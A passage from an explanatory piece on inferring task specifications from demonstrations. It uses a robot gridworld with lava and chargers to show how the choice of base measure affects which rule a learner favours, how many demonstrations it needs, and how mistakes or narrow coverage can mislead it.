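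If all 15 behaviours that satisfy "both" are equally likely, the learner needs about 50 demonstrations on average to see each of them at least once. If lava and chargers are rare, it needs about 2,500 just to see the run with four chargers. Usually the learner needs far fewer, because one counterexample eliminates a rival that does not contain the true task. If the task is "avoid lava", a single run on plain tiles rules out "both" and "reach a charger". Seeing such a run takes 16 demonstrations on average when behaviours are equally likely, and fewer than two when most tiles are plain.

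Eliminating supersets also takes demonstrations, and how many depends on the measure. If the true task is "both", it takes 72 demonstrations to reach odds of 100 to 1 against "avoid lava" with equal weights, but five if lava and chargers are rare.

### Where the choice still decides

With few examples, the choice of measure can decide whether the data outweigh the prior. Suppose a learner initially considers "reach a charger" ten times as plausible as "both" because it is simpler. After three demonstrations that satisfy both rules, the learner favours "both" by 8 to 1 if the measure uses equal weights, but still favours "reach a charger" by 3.7 to 1 if the measure makes lava and chargers rare.

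The guarantee for subsets no longer holds if the demonstrator makes mistakes, because a larger rule may fit more of the data. In the earlier example, all ten demonstrations reached a charger but one touched lava. Under equal weights, "both" scored 9.9 nats higher than "reach a charger". With rare lava and chargers, "both" scores 9.6 nats and "reach a charger" scores 10.7, so the same ten runs favour the looser rule by almost 3 to 1.

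Demonstrations may also cover only a narrow part of what the task allows. Suppose the task is only to reach a charger, and by default chargers turn up at 10% of steps and lava at 1%. Ten demonstrations in a row will all miss lava 73% of the time, because lava is rare. A learner that gives all behaviours equal weight would then favour "both" by 2.3 million to 1, whereas with the right measure the odds would be only 1.4 to 1. If the learner assumes that demonstrations contain no mistakes, one that touches lava would correct the error, but a robot might act on the false ban for a long time before it sees one.

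When two candidate specifications are not nested, such as "avoid lava" and "reach a charger", and every demonstration satisfies both, the base measure alone determines which has the higher likelihood. If that ranking is wrong, more demonstrations increase confidence in it until one violates either specification.

The base measure also determines which differences between rules affect their sizes. For endless runs over independent random tiles, "reach a charger" and "return to a charger again and again" both have size 1. Suppose instead that after each step the robot has a 1% chance of parking permanently on its current tile. It reaches a charger with probability 0.98, but returns to one again and again only if it eventually parks on one, which has probability 1/3. Each demonstration that ends with the robot parked on a charger then favours the stricter rule by 2.9 to 1.
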